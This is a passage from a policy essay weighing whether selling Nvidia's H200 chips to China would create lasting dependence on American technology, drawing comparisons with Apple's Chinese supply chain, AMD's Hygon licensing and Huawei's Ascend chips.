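Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. McGuire said that he and his colleagues in government had assumed China could do this without losing performance. Huawei's difficulty was making enough chips to connect. Chip quality is also improving slowly. McGuire read Huawei's published plans to mean that China would not have a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, five years after the H100's release. In June 2026 Feith said that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged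 the H100.

Feith and McGuire both expect the gap to widen. Feith cites a forecast that Nvidia's best chip could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. McGuire puts the figure at 26 times, comparing an Nvidia chip due in the third quarter of that year with the one Huawei plans to release the same year. These forecasts rely on the companies' own plans, which may change, and both men favour strict controls. But if the forecasts are even roughly right, an H200 bought in 2026 would remain better than anything China could make for at least another year.

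### Experience and time

Engineers also learn from using the chips. A team that trains a large model has to divide the work among thousands of processors, keep them supplied with data and recover when some of them fail. Some of this experience applies only to Nvidia's hardware and CUDA, but much of it would be useful on a cluster of Huawei chips. Like the skills Apple's suppliers acquired, this experience is know-how, although the engineers gain it largely by themselves.

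There is little direct evidence of how much they learn this way. Fortune (2025) quoted Huang in October as saying that about half the world's AI researchers were in China and that he would like the world to run on American know-how. He was arguing for sales, but his argument depends on the assumption that these researchers will build valuable things with Nvidia's products.

Chinese developers may also learn to build more efficient models because they are short of chips. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models with two to three trillion. Developers with plenty of chips would have less reason to look for such savings, but they could run more experiments to find them.

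A sale could also give China's chipmakers time. According to a summary in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, Pottinger and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, argue that China will import chips until it can make its own and then use its industrial capacity to outproduce the United States. In the meantime, Chinese AI companies would stay competitive by using Nvidia's chips instead of waiting for Huawei's. Their models would attract customers and investment that might later support a domestic chip industry.

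But the time would help the AI companies more directly than the chipmakers. An H200 in a ByteDance data centre does nothing to improve a Chinese chip factory, and it may take an order away from Huawei. The Economist predicted that if Nvidia lost China, Huawei would have the market to itself and could build chips and software to rival Nvidia's. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

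Feith rejects the idea that China makes its own technology because of export controls. He points out that China came to dominate or supply itself in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. His examples show that Beijing pursues self-reliance whether or not the United States restricts sales. Restrictions could still speed up that effort, since a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has another reason to buy Huawei's.

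### Closer parallels to Apple

Selling China the machines that make chips is much more like what Apple did than selling it finished chips. Feith notes that finished AI chips give China compute now, while chipmaking equipment gives it the ability to make advanced chips in the future. An H200 does calculations until it wears out or becomes obsolete, whereas a lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto silicon, can help produce chips for years.

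Companies that sell the equipment also send engineers to install, adjust and repair it in the customer's factory and to teach the staff how to run it. Apple's engineers did similar work at its suppliers, often on equipment Apple had bought. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, components and servicing, which weakens controls on American companies. The comparison with Apple has limits, because a toolmaker teaches its customers to operate a machine but not to build one.

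Controls on this equipment appear to have had a large effect. The United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep China from obtaining extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips. Feith credits this effort with preventing China from producing such chips at scale. McGuire calls the machines the most complicated on earth and thinks they may be the hardest thing for China to replace.

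High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, is an intermediate case between a finished chip and a chipmaking machine. Pottinger and Tobin cite reports that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on this memory, which have held back China's efforts to build AI chips. Buying the memory would not teach Huawei how to make it, but it would let Huawei finish more of its own chips.

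AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, provides another close parallel. In 2016 it agreed to license its server processor design to a joint venture with a Chinese partner, Tianjin Haiguang, for $293 million plus royalties. The venture produced Hygon-branded processors that closely resembled AMD's own. AMD said it had briefed US agencies beforehand and heard no objections. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted Hygon's access to American technology, and AMD did not license its later designs to the venture.

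By then the Chinese engineers had a working design that they could study and modify, and Hygon went on to develop new processors. Buying finished chips would not have given them that. The AMD agreement differed from Apple's work with its suppliers because it transferred knowledge of processor design and left the manufacturing to others. But in both cases the Chinese side could still make new products after the American company stopped helping.

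## Whether sales would keep China dependent on American technology

AMD's Chinese partner went on designing processors after AMD stopped helping it. Supporters of Nvidia's sales expect lock-in to leave its customers with much less freedom, whereas in McGee's history it was the American company that became dependent. These are different kinds of dependence:

| Who depends on what | Example | Why leaving is costly |
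|---|---|---|
| A customer on a supplier | Chinese AI developers on Nvidia | They would have to adapt and retest their software |
| A company on the country that makes its goods | Apple on China | It would have to rebuild factories, supplier networks and skills elsewhere |
| A company on a market | Apple and Nvidia on Chinese buyers | It would lose revenue |

Lock-in, a customer's dependence on a supplier, would give Washington power over China, whereas Apple's need for Chinese factories and customers gives Beijing power over Apple.

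Strictly speaking, only a customer who would otherwise leave is locked in. Suppose that Huawei's chips were worth *a* dollars a year more to a company than Nvidia's, that the company planned to use them for *T* years, and that moving its software would cost *S* dollars once. It would switch if

*a* × *T* > *S*

As long as Nvidia's chips are better, *a* is negative, and the company stays even if moving costs nothing. But it may also fear losing its supply. If switching would spare it an expected loss of *r* dollars a year from a cut-off, it switches if

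(*a* + *r*) × *T* > *S*

Either Washington or Beijing could cut off a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's chips, so *r* may be large.

### Apple's dependence on Chinese factories

Apple can move the final assembly of iPhones more easily than the rest of its production, because the component makers, tooling engineers and temporary workers who arrive before each launch are still concentrated in China. Apple's suppliers began assembling iPhones in India in 2017. By 2025, according to Bloomberg, India made about one in five iPhones, still using many Chinese components. In July 2025 Bloomberg also reported that Foxconn had called home more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians from its iPhone factories in India. Chinese officials had earlier encouraged agencies and local governments to limit transfers of technology and equipment to India. People in China had much of the know-how that Apple needed in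 India, and Beijing could make it harder for them to pass it on.

McGee argues that this dependence makes it hard for Apple to refuse Beijing's demands. Apple removed the New York Times app from its Chinese store in 2016 and many apps for evading censorship in 2017. In 2018 it moved Chinese users' iCloud data to a local company's servers. Apple says it obeys the law wherever it operates. Any foreign company running an app store in China would have faced similar demands, so the factories are only part of the explanation. Apple also had a large market to protect, since Greater China brought in about $67 billion, or 17% of its sales, in fiscal 2024.

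In 2026, after a worldwide shortage of memory chips had forced it to raise prices, Apple opened talks to add two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and YMTC, according to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). Apple did not need formal American approval. But the Pentagon lists both companies among businesses it believes support the Chinese military, so Cook appealed to Trump administration officials to soften the political reaction.

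The first reports of Apple's plan to use Chinese memory chips concerned devices for the Chinese market. By late July, Apple was proposing to use the chips in products sold anywhere outside the United States, according to *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026). Micron, the only sizeable American memory maker, warned officials that such purchases could destroy the domestic industry. Even with political approval, Apple might not get the chips, because the Chinese supplier, CXMT, had long been short of capacity, as Yang (2026) noted in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*.

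This would be a weaker dependence than Apple's reliance on Chinese factories. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026) reports that Apple buys most of its working memory from Micron and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Apple could presumably keep buying from them. But its reported attempt to source CXMT chips shows that a shortage can lead Apple to seek new Chinese suppliers even while it moves assembly to India.

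### Nvidia's dependence on China

Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan much as Apple depends on factories in China. China matters to Nvidia mainly as a market. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. That was at most about 4% of its revenue, if it earned at least the $60 billion a quarter that an interviewer attributed to it in April.

A valuable market can still influence a company's behaviour. Huang lobbied for months before Washington relaxed its rules on the H200, as AsiaOne notes. But McGee's account of how Apple came to depend on Chinese factories provides little evidence of what would happen to Nvidia, and the third premise depends mostly on whether Chinese customers would come to rely on American technology.

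### The case for selling

In July 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this a "sliding scale". The United States would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Nvidia's products stayed attractive. The Biden administration had instead tried to "freeze" China's access at a fixed level while American technology moved ahead.

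Huang made the case at length in April 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang*. He said developers want their software to run on as many machines as possible, and that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, including in every major cloud service. CUDA is also mature, so when a program fails, its developer can usually assume the fault is in the new code, not in Nvidia's underlying software. As more developers use CUDA, they write more tools for it, which attract more developers.

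Huang also argues that if China's many AI developers had to use Huawei's chips, they would write tools for Huawei's platform and find its faults. China is also the largest source of open models, which anyone can download and run. If Chinese developers designed those models to run best on Huawei's chips, customers in India, Africa or the Middle East would have a reason to buy the chips too. Nvidia could therefore lose customers far outside China if it didn't sell there. As a precedent, Huang cited the American telecoms industry, which he said American policy had driven out of most of the world. Pottinger and Tobin attribute that industry's decline to its bet on China.

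Washington would gain something from sales even if China kept making its own chips, provided Nvidia's presence slowed the growth of a rival platform by a few years.

### Cars, phones and processors

Patel objected that Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple had sold excellent phones there without locking customers in, and that Chinese companies had gone on to dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said that a driver can change brands from one day to the next, but computing platforms are hard to replace. His examples were x86, the processor design that Intel and AMD use, and Arm, whose designs run most phones.

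Huang's reply addressed the cars but not the phones. The iPhone is a computing platform with its own developers and applications, which makes it much closer to Nvidia's business than a Tesla is. One reason Chinese customers can easily switch from the iPhone is that they do much of their messaging and paying in WeChat, which also works on Chinese brands' phones. PyTorch plays a roughly similar role in AI. Many researchers write their programs with this set of tools, which can pass the work to different makers' chips. The less code developers write directly in CUDA, the easier it is for them to leave Nvidia.

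Intel's experience supports Huang better. The Chinese government has promoted domestic processors for more than 20 years, yet Intel still earned over a quarter of its revenue in China in 2024. A determined company can leave x86, as Apple did between 2020 and 2023 when it replaced the Intel processors in its Macs with its own Arm-based designs. Apple gave customers translation software so that their old programs would still run. It could make the switch because it controlled both the computer and the operating system.

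According to Rhodium Group, Huawei is developing software to translate CUDA programs for its own chips. It used a similar method on its phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system could at first run Android applications, and Huawei dropped that compatibility in 2024, once developers had begun to write for HarmonyOS itself. But Huawei launched HarmonyOS after the United States had cut it off from Google's services, so the example shows both that a Chinese company can replace an American platform and that American restrictions can give it a reason to do so.

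### The cost of changing chips

American AI companies already use several kinds of chip. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Google mostly uses its own. OpenAI has agreements with AMD and writes much of its low-level code with Triton, a tool that can produce programs for chips from more than one maker.

Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said Google and Amazon had invested heavily in the company when Nvidia was not ready to, and Anthropic used their chips in return. He added that moving a model takes a lot of work and that Nvidia's engineers can often double the speed of a lab's software. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so. The investments do help explain why Anthropic went to the trouble of switching, but it still managed to switch.

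Large companies can bear the cost of moving their software more easily because they spread it over more chips. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year. A company with 100,000 H200s, worth about $3 billion, might need 100 engineers for a year, which would cost $30 million, or 1% of the value of the chips. A start-up with 100 H200s, worth $3 million, might need five engineers for a year, which would cost $1.5 million, or 50%. These staffing figures are guesses, but they suggest why lock-in could be strong for thousands of small developers and weak for large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which buy most of the chips.

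Switching away from American chips may also be getting easier. Patel suggested that AI models will probably become good at writing fast low-level code for particular chips, because a computer can easily check whether the code is correct and how quickly it runs.

Chinese developers still face a harder move than Anthropic did. Google's and Amazon's chips compete with Nvidia's, whereas Huawei's are slower. In 2025 Rhodium Group also judged CUDA much easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. That August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. It kept trying to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model.

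*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (Ng, 2025) gives a more encouraging example for Huawei. Engineers used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. That model was modified from one DeepSeek had already trained, so it is weak evidence that Huawei's chips could have trained the original.

Patel also accused Huang of contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that buyers who cannot get a better option take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei gains customers when Nvidia leaves, but it also means those customers are worse off with Huawei's chips, which is what opponents of the sales want. The more Chinese companies prefer Nvidia, the more compute they lose when they cannot buy from it.

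### Beijing's response to the chips

The Chinese government could also break any lock-in. Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new installations of the H20, even while Chinese companies were buying it in large numbers. Buyers could see from the rules which way policy was moving, even without enforcement. In September 2025 Beijing went further, telling the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which Ng took as a sign of confidence in China's own industry.

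The H200 is a clearer test because Washington had approved the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Beijing is holding up large-scale imports because it is reluctant to rely more on American technology.

In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese "addiction" to American chips was a myth. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said that month that "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better" and perhaps to take the lead. Pottinger treated the statement as authoritative because the association's charter commits it to Communist Party doctrine. But such language is common in Chinese organisations' charters, and an association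 of chip companies would want the government to keep supporting them.

Beijing's spending is better evidence of its intentions. Pottinger said that it had set aside nearly $70 billion for the semiconductor industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He also said that China had already spent at least four times as much as Congress provided in the 2022 CHIPS Act, which was about $53 billion. That is true only if the new money counts as spent:

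($145 billion + $70 billion) ÷ $53 billion ≈ 4.1

$145 billion ÷ $53 billion ≈ 2.7

Either way, a government that has spent so much is unlikely to let its chipmakers fail for lack of customers.

But Beijing's restrictions also partly support Huang's argument. Beijing would have little need to keep the H200 out if Chinese companies were ready to choose Huawei. It seems to fear that they would keep buying Nvidia's chips if allowed to, which is what Lutnick hopes for. Rhodium Group adds that American officials who talk openly about getting China addicted to American technology help Chinese hardliners argue for self-reliance.

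### Whether controls sped up self-reliance

Ng writes that China greatly increased its semiconductor research and investment after the United States began restricting AI chips. Rhodium Group says the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, although in mid-2025 it also thought it was too early to call them a failure.

China's drive for chip self-sufficiency predates the export controls. It set up its main state chip fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025 a year later, when its companies could still buy Nvidia's best products. The fund's rounds grew from about $22 billion in 2014 to $29 billion in 2019 and $47 billion in 2024. Controls may explain part of the increase, but the AI boom may too. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and demand for AI chips would have risen sharply even without them.

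The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's. Before 2022, a Chinese developer who chose Huawei usually got a worse chip and more work. Afterwards, the same choice also protected the company against the next American restriction, which is the *r* in the inequality above. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to keep hedging this way even when they can buy from Nvidia. It also considers the sliding scale flawed, because if Washington allows exports of better chips whenever Huawei improves, Chinese companies can get better Nvidia chips by supporting Huawei.

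These hedging customers could help Huawei improve, as Apple's demands helped its suppliers. ByteDance and DeepSeek could find faults in CANN and press for better chips. But Huawei can benefit only from customers it can supply. At a conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, called production capacity the main bottleneck, according to Pottinger. If that is right, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would do little to raise Huawei's output until China had more and better chip factories, though a guaranteed market might help pay for them.

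### Why both sides cite the same facts

Huang points out that Huawei has had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies have gone public. He believes that if Nvidia had kept selling freely, most Chinese developers would have stayed with CUDA and Huawei would have remained small. Pottinger assumes that Beijing would have subsidised its chipmakers anyway, so China would have nearly the same chip industry as it has now and its AI companies would have had far more compute. Huawei's record year is consistent with both accounts.

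The years before the controls offer a partial test. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and most developers still chose Nvidia. This suggests that unrestricted sales left Huawei with fewer customers but did not stop it from developing chips. Huawei returned to the market in 2024, while Nvidia was selling hundreds of thousands of H20s in China. By then, however, buyers had seen Washington cut off better chips and had reason to want a second supplier.

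Huang may therefore be right that the controls lost Nvidia a dependent market, but wrong that new sales would win it back. Rhodium Group thinks keeping China dependent was arguably workable before October 2022 but no longer is. A Chinese company that bought H200s in 2026 would know that Washington had already banned and then allowed the H20, and that Beijing might block the next delivery. It could use the H200s while paying engineers to prepare its software for Huawei's chips.
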